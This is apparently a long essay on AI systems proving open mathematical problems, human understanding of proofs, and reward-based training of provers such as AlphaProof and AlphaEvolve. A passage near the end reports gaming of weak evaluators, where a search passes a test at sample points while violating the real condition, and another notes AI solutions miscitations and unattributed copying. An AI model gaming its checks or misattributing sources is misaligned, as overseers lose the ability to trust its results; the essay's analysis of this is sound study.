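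Other mathematicians at the congress interpreted the same history differently. Yu Deng, who also received a Fields Medal, predicted that people will supply new theories and ideas while AI does some of the technical details. As the AI gets stronger, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Jordan Ellenberg described a similar shift in a 2014 book. Many calculations no longer count as research now that a laptop can do them, and if machines take over today's research, he wrote, mathematicians will "reclassify that research as 'computation.'"

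If an ability stops counting as research whenever a machine acquires it, no achievement could ever disprove the claim that AI systems don't do research. But the earlier reclassifications were reasonable. Mathematicians who handed long calculations to computers found harder and more interesting things to do, and nobody now thinks the calculations were the best part. Critics can allow for such changes and still make a testable claim by saying in advance which abilities would count. The July paper listed posing good questions and forming concepts before the famous proofs arrived, so a critic who points to those abilities now is not changing the standard after the fact.

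The trend also covers a narrower range than Tsimerman's argument needs. Arithmetic, contest problems and famous conjectures differ greatly in difficulty, but in each case somebody supplies a precise question and the system answers it. Progress on such questions is weak evidence about an ability they don't test. Tsimerman could fairly reply that contest problems and research also looked like different kinds of work until the same models did both. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, also thinks that mathematicians focus too much on what the models can do now and too little on where they are heading. But he thought the evidence at the time was consistent both with a ceiling on new ideas and with no ceiling.

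Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected that about 99% of current questions would have answers by the end of 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's model had still produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems it had tried.

### Questions that people had already asked

The counts show that, in most areas of mathematics, current systems can settle precise questions that experts had worked on for decades, usually with a general proof. The claim that these systems succeed only on contest problems or through lucky searches is therefore wrong.

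However, people had stated all of these problems beforehand. Khot's conjecture and Aaronson and Kuperberg's question came from mathematicians who saw that there was something worth asking. In the collection at Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams writes that mathematicians not only solve open problems from the literature but also have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Yet he also thinks the era in which the ability to solve problems distinguished a mathematician is ending.

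Defenders can answer that a long proof contains many smaller questions that nobody supplied. Danus generated thousands of intermediate claims on its way to one theorem. The October papers also build on each other. Four of them cite the 7/8 theorem, and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results in the release. That looks much like a research program. But a person chose the final target each time, and the system could judge a lemma by whether it helped to reach that target, a test that isn't available to a mathematician proposing a new conjecture.

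The success rates are hard to interpret because they depend so much on which problems are chosen. For OpenAI's ten results in August, Understanding AI guessed that the company had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, compared with 9% in October. The drop probably reflects different problems or a different standard for including them, rather than a model that had become five times worse.

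Henry Wilton, in the same collection of reactions, complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selects problems or how often it fails, and said that any serious scientific discussion needs this information. OpenAI did publish the total number of problems it attempted, which gives an overall failure rate, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the 4,000 were typical of mathematics or chosen because they looked promising. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

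A fixed public list avoids some of this. Epoch AI maintains a list of 50 open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from the AI. It did not count one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning sharply from the AI's. By August, AI systems had solved three of the 50, mostly among the less interesting ones.

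Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody publishes a failure rate for human mathematicians either, and that theirs is presumably very high on problems like these. They can also point out that if an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, a system can fail nine times out of ten and still transform mathematics. The objection is weaker against the count of the top 100 than against the October figures, because the count's denominator does not depend on which problems a company tried. But the count has its own bias, because companies have good reason to spend extra effort on famous problems. A result of 32 in 100 therefore doesn't imply that a system would solve a third of the questions an ordinary specialist works on.

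Fame is also a poor measure of importance. A ranking by mentions favors problems that have a name and are easy to state. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. It is one of the best-known open problems, but it has few connections to the rest of mathematics. Meanwhile, a question that a whole field depends on may be almost unknown outside that field.

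Attempts to measure importance directly have a different weakness. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems listed by ProofAtlas, a website that tracks mathematical results. According to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare the problems in pairs, and a statistical model turns these judgments into a ranking. The criteria include how central a problem is to its field, how far it reaches into others, and how famous it is. ProofAtlas cautions that the ranking is "not an expert consensus". The measure is also a little circular, because language models picked the important problems and another language model solved some of them.

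The reply to this is stronger when it comes from specialists. Wu noticed that people still insisted the problems solved in their own fields were not so important, but Wu had "already passed that stage". When an expert reads a list and finds nearly every major problem in the field on it, that is better evidence than either ranking. Leech and colleagues also judged at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal.

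All of this evidence concerns questions that people had already asked. Tao worries that AI systems are using up good open problems, which he says are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison 2026). He also says that mathematicians may now stop sharing promising directions because a mere rumor can set off a huge AI effort. Scarcity would be less of a worry if the systems could replace the problems they solve with equally good ones.

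A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson mocked this by imagining G. H. Hardy receiving pages of strange identities from Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, and asking him who had requested them. This is a good defense of anyone's right to solve a problem, but the comparison fails because the October papers answered questions that mathematicians had been asking for years, while nobody had asked for Ramanujan's identities.

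Barak replies with a forecast that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed, but he doesn't offer evidence from existing systems. A more modest reply comes from djbinder, who points out that mathematics is cumulative and that a proven theorem stays proven. On that ground, the July paper was wrong to say that solvers do not expand mathematical knowledge, whoever chose the questions. A later ranking could measure whether solvers also expand the set of questions worth asking. If somebody repeats djbinder's count in ten years, it should include how many of the most-discussed problems an AI system was the first to pose.

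## The case that the goal of mathematics is human understanding

A proven theorem stays proven, as djbinder points out, but people can stop understanding it. The geometer William Thurston saw this happen to some of his own early work. In his 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. Theorems are one means of doing that. If he is right, an AI system that settles a hundred open problems has supplied material for research, and its contribution depends on what people understand afterwards.

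### A field that emptied and a field that grew

As a graduate student, Thurston worked on foliations, which fill a space with layers as pages fill a book. He quickly proved some dramatic theorems, including a condition that determines exactly which manifolds have a foliation. (A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth.) Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from the subject, and students stopped studying it. Some people told Thurston, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

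William Thurston thought mathematicians had left foliation theory because of the way he had written and because he had misjudged what they wanted. He believed many approachable questions were still open. His papers followed the conventional, formidable style and relied on readers who already shared his background. Hints such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation" mystified most readers, so newcomers struggled to learn the key proofs. People wanted answers, as he had supposed, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to earn credit by proving their own theorems. By 1994 he thought few mathematicians understood foliations nearly as well as the experts had when he was a student.

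Thurston worked differently on three-dimensional manifolds. He conjectured that they all have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved this for a large class of them. Most topologists knew little of the geometry he was using, so he concentrated on teaching it. He sent course notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers formed seminars on the notes and reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. He was slow to publish the theorems he could prove, which left room for others to prove them and get the credit.

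This field grew as other people found new proofs of his theorem, and their proofs led to further mathematics. Thurston concluded that his colleagues had needed his way of thinking more than his proof. He also doubted that extending his proof would settle the full conjecture, which Perelman later proved using Hamilton's Ricci flow instead.

These are one man's recollections of two fields, and the fields differed in other ways. The Poincaré conjecture, for example, attracted people to three-dimensional manifolds. But the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on who proves the theorems. If one fast human prover could drive people out of a field with answers that few could learn from, a system that answers hundreds of questions in a day could do the same to many fields at once. Group theory, where Xiaolei Wu found nearly all the major open problems in OpenAI's October release, is a field to watch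 for this effect.

### What a formal proof leaves out

Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative, the rate at which a quantity changes. One can picture it as the slope of a tangent line, as a speed, or as what a curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope, or define it formally with two small quantities, ε and δ. Thurston lists seven such ways of thinking and remembers working hard to absorb each one and reconcile it with the others. They are logically equivalent, so a formal proof needs only one.

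He interpreted the controversy over the computer proof of the four color theorem in the same way. He thought few people seriously doubted the theorem, and that critics objected because the proof didn't help them understand why it was true. He compared this to someone new to computers who prints the first 10,000 primes and then realizes that a list of answers isn't what they wanted.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending himself in the essay. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized mathematics that relies on intuition and speculation, using his work on three-dimensional manifolds as an example. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they admired his account of understanding but thought he had steered the discussion away from "the ultimate goal of proof in the written record".

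In 1994, mathematicians had to divide their time between producing the reliable written record that Jaffe and Quinn asked for and helping other people understand the mathematics. AI systems that write Lean can produce that record without explaining anything to anyone. Thurston thought at the time that formal proofs were out of reach and mostly irrelevant, so he had little reason to consider this possibility.

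A correct proof that nobody can follow still settles a question. If it shows that a conjecture is false, people can stop trying to prove the conjecture. Thurston noticed that people sometimes want an accepted result only so that they can quote and rely on it, and mathematicians began to use his own theorem this way before he had fully documented it. Thurston's view is therefore compatible with valuing opaque proofs, though it implies that they leave most of the work undone.

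### Work that earns no credit

Bessis says that the mathematical profession discourages work that builds understanding. His essay on the theorem economy opens with Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding. He distinguishes "official math", the chain of deductions from axioms to theorems, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental techniques that mathematicians use to extend official math. In his half-joking list of the profession's unspoken rules, "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative". He also quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

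He thinks his best theorem is one he never wrote down. It came to him on the morning of his last invited conference talk, so he could only add it as an informal remark at the bottom of the final slide. He hoped some young mathematician would work out the details, but later saw that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. Thurston's story about foliations describes the same problem on a larger scale. An AI company that announces a hard-to-read proof may have the same effect, because proving the theorem would no longer earn anyone credit and explaining a proof has never earned much.

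In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that mathematicians give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit they have given to new proofs of open problems. Proofs used to be a good stand-in for understanding because a person had to understand the problem to find one. He thinks that proofs produced without understanding are no longer a good stand-in.

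Bessis's complaint is also a partial excuse for the AI companies. They pursued the achievement that mathematicians rewarded most, and mathematicians had been neglecting explanation long before that.

### The stages after a proof

Tao (2026) develops this general worry in stages in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay that grew out of his lecture at the July congress. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will soon do a reasonable share of research tasks, and asks what mathematicians would then want. He starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without doing any good.

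Pursuing only solutions produces false ones, such as the supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regularly received by email long before AI. So solutions need verification. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the system, so it also needs exposition. A readable paper still changes little until other mathematicians accept the result and work it into their own research, which Tao calls digestion. The last stage is canonicalization, in which the result becomes part of the standard theory. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect it to related results, and put it in the textbooks. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and the most valuable. AI systems depend on it too, because they learned mathematics from the resulting textbooks and theories.

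In the past, a person who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique, other people took it up, and somebody eventually wrote a textbook, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of all this work. Tao cites Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He expects this to happen with AI, partly because generative models optimize for how an answer looks and partly because the industry profits from achievements that are easy to announce.

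Even verification may not give a clear verdict when a proof is written in ordinary language. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs (2026)* distinguishes among confirmed errors, gaps that the reader cannot fill, and omitted derivations that the reader can recover without changing the claim. It has a further category for checks too shallow to support any judgment. In one case, a reviewer checked a central constant and found the argument consistent, but did not claim to have rederived every estimate. An expert who reports no errors may therefore have verified only part of a proof.

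Tao's most original point is that exposition can become too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of which parts they found difficult, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. AI systems tend to write flawless sentences but dwell on trivialities and rush through the interesting step, and more polishing could make every step look equally easy. Tao remembers finding the analyst Jean Bourgain's papers very frustrating, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by working through them, and he later sought them out.

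He predicts what he calls proof indigestion, in which proofs pile up faster than people can verify them, write them up, referee them and absorb them. This was already beginning in August, when the site that collects Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, including a substantial number that no expert had volunteered to check. Some of the people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

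He proposes as a rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. He also considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it. This is a sensible standard for journals because it makes somebody responsible for the explanation. But "incomplete" is an odd word for a formally verified proof, because other people could safely build on the theorem without an explanation. The rule also depends on having human authors, and journals couldn't enforce it on a company that posts hundreds of manuscripts on its own site.

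Tao thinks that acceptance is a slow, human process that authors and their tools cannot optimize by themselves, and that AI can help least with canonicalization. The first claim is nearly true by definition, as long as humans do the accepting. The second is a forecast, and earlier forecasts about what AI would find hard have often been wrong.

### Three rounds of *First Proof*

Mathematicians' complaints about AI writing could come from a few bad examples, so it helps to have experts judge many proofs under the same conditions. *First Proof* has run three rounds of such a test in 2026, each with ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not made public, so that no system could look up the answers.

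In the informal February round, Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas from larger works, encrypted the answers and gave everyone about a week. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the AI systems together solved at least six. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and the organizers could not always tell how much of the work people had done. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten questions, and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

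For the second round, in June, the organizers ran the systems themselves, giving them 24 hours and no human help. They first tried the candidate problems on several public models and discarded two of the problems, one because its answer followed immediately from a published result. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the 39 solutions random animal names and sent each to two or three referees, who chose between four verdicts, from essentially flawless to rejection. Referees could comment on the exposition, but a correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly written or poorly referenced it was, so the verdicts measured almost nothing but correctness.

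The referees often complained that the solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes attributing a key claim to "standard arguments" without justifying it. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the results in question. One problem was a variation on a theorem by Richard Schwartz about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Several solutions borrowed his phrasing line by line, along with terms and labels he had invented, without citing him.

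The October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Its results appear below beside the earlier ones.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest proof the contributors allowed | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | anyone who wanted to | *First Proof* | *First Proof* |
| Systems with formal grades | none | 4 | 5 |
| What the grades measured | – | mainly correctness | correctness, exposition, attribution |
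| Problems that at least one system solved | at least 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Problems that the best system solved | – | 7 | 9 |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system in June solved "six or seven" problems. The figure of seven follows from First Proof (2026), which reports that the two systems in both rounds, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's own entry, each solved two more problems in October than in June. Both also cost less in October than in June, when they cost $3,200 and $117.

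Correctness scores in October ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery (2026)* also reports results for the three weaker systems. MerLean had four correct solutions and Anthropic's Siege had three, though Siege submitted answers to only five of the problems. Humanize, which ran on a model anyone can download, had none.

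The scores for exposition and citations were much lower. First Proof reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

This is the best evidence that correct AI proofs are often hard for experts to read, because the experts graded the writing separately and did not know which system had written what. But the referees scored only AI solutions, so nobody knows how the contributors' own proofs would have done on the same scale, and mathematicians may not write clearly either. The citation scores also suggest that ordinary engineering may fix some of the problems referees complain about. ProofCouncil uses GPT-6 Astra as its main model and adds more steps and other models, which raised the number of problems with adequate citation from four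 to seven.

### Comparisons with human texts

A few studies do have a human baseline. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving (2026)* compared AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with the standard English translation by Thomas Heath. The human proofs average 314 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6, 568 for Claude Opus and 702 for Claude Fable, and the AI proofs cite more earlier results on average. But a longer proof can be easier to follow if it leaves less for the reader to work out, and Euclid's text has had more time to reach its final form than almost any other human text.

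Research papers are a fairer comparison. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) examines 11 problems that AI had reportedly solved or made substantial progress on, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the unit distance conjecture. It compares the public accounts of the AI results with 58 human-written papers on the same problems. It pairs each AI account with up to five human papers of similar length, giving 31 pairs.

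Ding measured six features of the texts. For most of them, he trained a simple program to tell two kinds of mathematical writing apart by their words and phrases. To measure how much a text explains its methods, for example, he trained it to distinguish methods papers from announcements of results, and a text's score is the probability that it belongs with the methods papers. The measure of connections between fields instead relies on how a text links its claims, objects and fields.

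The table shows the difference between AI and human texts in standard deviations of the human papers on the same problem. A positive number means the AI texts scored higher, and brackets show the 95% interval.

| What the measure captures | Main analysis, 11 problems | Complete AI texts, 5 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to resolve the problem | +1.01 (0.05 to 2.08) | +0.05 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 (0.17 to 1.46) | +0.58 (−0.41 to 1.55) |
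| Explaining methods | −1.18 (−1.85 to −0.53) | −0.53 (−2.06 to 1.20) |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 (−1.27 to −0.19) | −0.32 (−1.44 to 0.97) |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 (−1.90 to −0.39) | −0.11 (−0.78 to 0.72) |
| Generality | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.23) | −0.90 (−1.57 to −0.26) |

Ding's main analysis fits well with the view that the goal of mathematics is human understanding. The AI accounts gave more weight to closing the problem and linking fields, while the human papers gave more weight to methods, limits and what to ask next. The direction of these differences did not change when Ding left out any one problem.

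But the main analysis scored structured summaries of the AI work. The second column shows the results when Ding used the complete AI texts, which were available for only five problems. Every difference kept its direction, but five of the six intervals now include zero, and the differences in resolving the problem and raising further questions nearly disappear. Some of the original contrast may come from the summaries, though five problems are too few to rule out large differences.

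The sample of human papers is also small. Of the 58 papers, 35 concern the Navier–Stokes problem or the closely related Euler equations, and five problems have only one human paper each. With one paper there is no spread to measure a difference against, so it is unclear what a standard deviation means for those five problems.

The pattern also has a likely explanation unrelated to AI. Accounts of a solved problem tend to stress that it is solved, while papers written when a problem is still open tend to discuss limits and next steps. It would be better to compare AI solutions with human solutions of equally old problems.

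Ding says that the study describes how people and companies present results, and that it cannot show how a system reasoned or whether a proof is correct. Word counts also cannot show whether anyone learned from a text. A paper could score high on explaining methods and still confuse its readers, as Thurston's papers on foliations might have.

### Seventeen million lines

Length is a plainer obstacle to understanding. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude appeared on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, which would take about 21 hours at the same speed. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

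Within five days the proof had shrunk to less than half a percent of its original length, so the original length was a poor guide to how complicated the argument has to be. But a shorter file is not necessarily clearer. Lean code spells out steps that any mathematician would skip, and one can shorten it by using more powerful automation, which hides the reasoning. Even 76,000 lines is a lot of code for a person to study.

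Code written by AI systems can also look unfamiliar. *Studying proof data with proof theory (2026)* used a language model to measure how far a text departs from the conventions of mathlib, Lean's shared library. Mathlib averaged 5.15 bits per token and OpenAI's library 7.00, where a higher number means the text was harder for the model to predict. Lean code that people had written for particular research projects averaged 6.67, so most of the difference is between research code and a carefully maintained library, and only a little is between AI and people. The measure mostly reflects the names used in proofs.

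Prose proofs have a similar problem. Readers criticized OpenAI's October papers as hard to follow, and *Reasoning is topologically simple (2026)* suggests that human authors may often publish a refined version of their reasoning. If the OpenAI papers are hard to follow because they lack this refinement, somebody could refine them afterwards.

People have already done this for some results. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Outside researchers re-proved the faster method for matrix multiplication within weeks. In July Tao published what he called a digestion of Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Four mathematicians applied the methods from the unit distance problem to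 another conjecture of Erdős, so they must have understood those methods well.

These cases show that AI proofs are not inherently opaque. But the results are all famous, and many experts dropped other work to read the proofs. Most of the 372 families of results in the October release have far fewer potential readers, and a specialist who finds ten of them in one field cannot spend a week on each.

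AI could also help people understand proofs. Thurston observed that mathematicians explain ideas best in conversation, because the listener can ask about whatever is unclear and the best explanation depends heavily on the listener. A system that answered an analyst's questions differently from a topologist's might do more to explain a difficult proof than any written paper. *First Proof* graded finished documents, so its low exposition scores provide little evidence about how well this would work. A system that explains a proof badly could also leave people wrongly believing they understand it. Tao's test of whether a person can give a correct expert talk afterwards would be a good way to check.

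### Delay or lasting failure

Mathematicians normally take a long time to understand new results, and they needed about four decades to see what Galois's groups were good for. A backlog a few months after the October release is therefore no evidence that the results will never be understood.

Some results remain hard to understand for a long time. Two decades after Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof, but a computer still had to check 633 cases. If experts spend years on an AI proof and can only shorten it, without explaining why the theorem is true, the difficulty probably lies in the proof or the theorem itself. If nobody has tried to understand the proof, the problem is a lack of readers, which better incentives or tools might fix.

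Ding suggests looking at later developments, such as whether other researchers reuse AI-generated methods and whether the questions that AI texts raise attract further work. Following Tao's stages, one could also record when somebody outside the company first fully explained each result, when its method first helped to prove something else, and when it entered a textbook. If human understanding is only delayed, these events would keep happening, though later than people would like. In a lasting failure, people would go on citing the theorems without using the methods, and the share of results that anyone can explain would fall each year.

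Citations alone could mislead, because AI systems can cite one another, as some of the October papers already do. If systems kept building on each other's results while no person followed the arguments, proven theorems would accumulate quickly, but Thurston would still consider it a failure. Someone who cares mainly about which statements are true would disagree with him, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

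The count would need a comparison group, since many papers written by people also have few readers. The October release suits such a study because its results share a date and cover 17 fields, so researchers could compare each result with a theorem that people proved in the same field and year.

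## How training on checkable answers produces problem solvers

People who hold these three views disagree about what mathematics is for, but most accept that the systems are much better at proving given statements than at the rest of a mathematician's work. The main explanation is how developers train them. A program can check a proof or a final answer, so a model can practice on millions of problems without anyone grading its work. Models get far less practice at choosing worthwhile questions and useful definitions, because no program can check those choices.

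### Learning from a pass or a fail

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A checkable reward is a score that a program computes. Mathematics offers two main kinds. For a problem with a numerical answer, the program compares the model's answer with an answer key. For a theorem stated in Lean, Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the proof. An answer key can reward a bad argument that ends at the right number, while the kernel checks every step.

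In each round of training, the developer supplies a target, such as a theorem in Lean, and the model writes many attempts. The checker marks each one as a pass or a fail, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a paper on an open prover, describes a common way to make the adjustment, which is to compare attempts at the same theorem. The training program takes each proof's score, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and one of four proofs passes. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful proof gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each, so the model becomes more likely to write proofs like the first and less likely to write proofs like the others.

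The model learns nothing if all four proofs fail or all four pass, because every score then equals the average. *Leanabell-Prover* therefore trained its model on theorems it could prove in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. The method works best on problems that a model can already solve some of the time, and it gives no help with an open problem while every attempt at it fails.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, gets around this difficulty. In Lean, one can build a proof with commands called tactics. Lean tracks the goals that remain to be proved, and each tactic changes them, for example by splitting "A and B" into two separate goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Chen and Jiang explain that AlphaProof treats building a proof as a game and uses the learning method of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaProof loses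 a point for each step, so shorter proofs score higher.

In this game, a neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain from any position. AlphaProof uses these to explore a tree of possible proofs. It picks a branch that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, runs several tactics in Lean, drops the ones that cause errors, and uses its estimates of the new positions to decide where to look next. When a goal splits into parts, it starts with the one that looks hardest, because that part determines how long the whole proof will be.

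The network learned first from ordinary text and code, then from proofs people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning needed many more problems than people had formalized, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Wrong translations did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can prove or disprove. The same kind of error did spoil the announcement about Erdős Problem 124, because there the meaning of the statement mattered.

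AlphaProof gave priority to statements that it had not yet proved or could prove only sometimes. Chen and Jiang call this criterion "interestingness", but it measures only how hard a statement is for AlphaProof at the time. A dull statement of the right difficulty would therefore get priority over an important one that was too easy.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practiced on variations of the problem. A language model wrote versions that were simpler, more general, analogous or slightly changed. AlphaProof could solve some of these, and it learned from those successes until it could solve the original. Mathematicians work in a similar way, as Lagrange did when he studied cubic equations to understand the quintic. But a mathematician sometimes finds that a variation is a better question than the original and pursues it instead, while AlphaProof used variations only to learn how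 to solve the original.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

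General-purpose models no longer need such specialized training to prove contest problems. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which a model that anyone can download, and that had no special training for the task, proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. Checkable rewards may still matter, since Jiang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the contest skills of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier general model from the company whose model *Eureka* uses.

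### What the training leaves out

In all of these methods, the target comes from outside the part of the system that earns the reward. A developer could reward a model for every new theorem that passes the kernel, but the easiest way to earn that reward would be to prove endless trivial sums, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. Some researchers have tried to reward interesting statements instead, which requires a way to measure how interesting a statement is.

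Definitions are even harder to score, because a definition in Lean needs no proof. Someone could define a number as "special" if it is even, greater than 17 and not divisible by 5, and the kernel would accept this as readily as the definition of a group. A model can introduce definitions while it works on a theorem, but its reward depends on whether the final proof passes, not on whether the definitions help with anything else. AlphaProof also penalizes each step, which favors a short trick over a longer route through a reusable idea. Someone who only wanted to prove Abel's theorem might have seen Galois's groups as an unnecessary detour.

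Explanation has no automatic check either. Experts can grade it, as they did for *First Proof*, but only a few dozen answers at a time, while a proof assistant's kernel can check millions of proofs.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that this route to discovery works only in subjects that have evaluators. This dependence on evaluators is also why people can trust the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, concludes that automated discovery is trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model itself, decides which results count.

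Still, models may have abilities that their training didn't reward. Before reinforcement learning, they are trained on a large part of the mathematical literature, which includes good questions and definitions. Practice at proving may also teach more general skills, such as noticing which facts matter. Training on checkable answers explains why the systems became so good at solving problems, but it is weaker evidence about what they can't do.

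### AlphaEvolve and its fixed score

Some problems have a graded score, which can guide a search long before any candidate solution passes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for solutions to such problems, using the score to choose which candidates to build on without changing its language model.

One example problem is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search would start with a random network, add or remove lines, and keep the changes that improve the score. AlphaEvolve instead changes programs that generate networks. The user writes an evaluator, which runs each program and scores its output, in this case by counting lines and subtracting a penalty for forbidden shapes. A language model receives some of the best programs and writes altered versions, and those that score well go into the next round. The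 best network for 50 points is highly symmetric, and a short program can generate it. Most mediocre networks have no such short program, so a search among programs favors orderly solutions.

In the mode the researchers used most, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for an object better than the best one found so far. One slow request to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

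Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems and matched it for 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for each, often without being experts in the field.

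The study is more informative than most announcements because it includes the failures. But the 67 problems are not a fair sample of mathematics, since most of them are about how large or small some quantity can be. AlphaEvolve finds examples, and finding one does not prove that no better one exists. A person who failed for months to improve a record might start to suspect that it was the best possible and try to prove that instead.

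In AlphaEvolve, only a person can change the evaluator, the scoring program that the user writes (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns that AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever this program measures. In that paper's algebraic geometry experiment, a perfect score sometimes came from weak tests. Georgiev and colleagues also saw a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at certain points, a program could pass the test and violate the condition between those points.

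The person also supplies judgment about what to look for. In one experiment, the researchers wanted a small set of points in a q-by-q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. After the researchers told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how, it eventually found such a set. Ignoring constant factors, these are about 94,000 and 1.03 million points for q = 10,201.

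A search can also find something that its score doesn't measure. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and four colleagues used AlphaEvolve to study the orderings of a deck of cards. They wanted to maximize a quantity that measures, loosely, how complicated the set of orderings between two given ones is. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, and the group then found that the sets in those cases formed high-dimensional cubes. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," he told Quanta Magazine. The score measured only size, so people had to recognize that the shape was the more interesting discovery.

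### Why the choice of lemmas matters

Proving, too, depends on more than speed. If a proof has 50 steps and there are three plausible moves at each step, there are 3^50 possible paths, or about 7 × 10^23. A computer that tried a million paths per second would need about 23 billion years to try them all.

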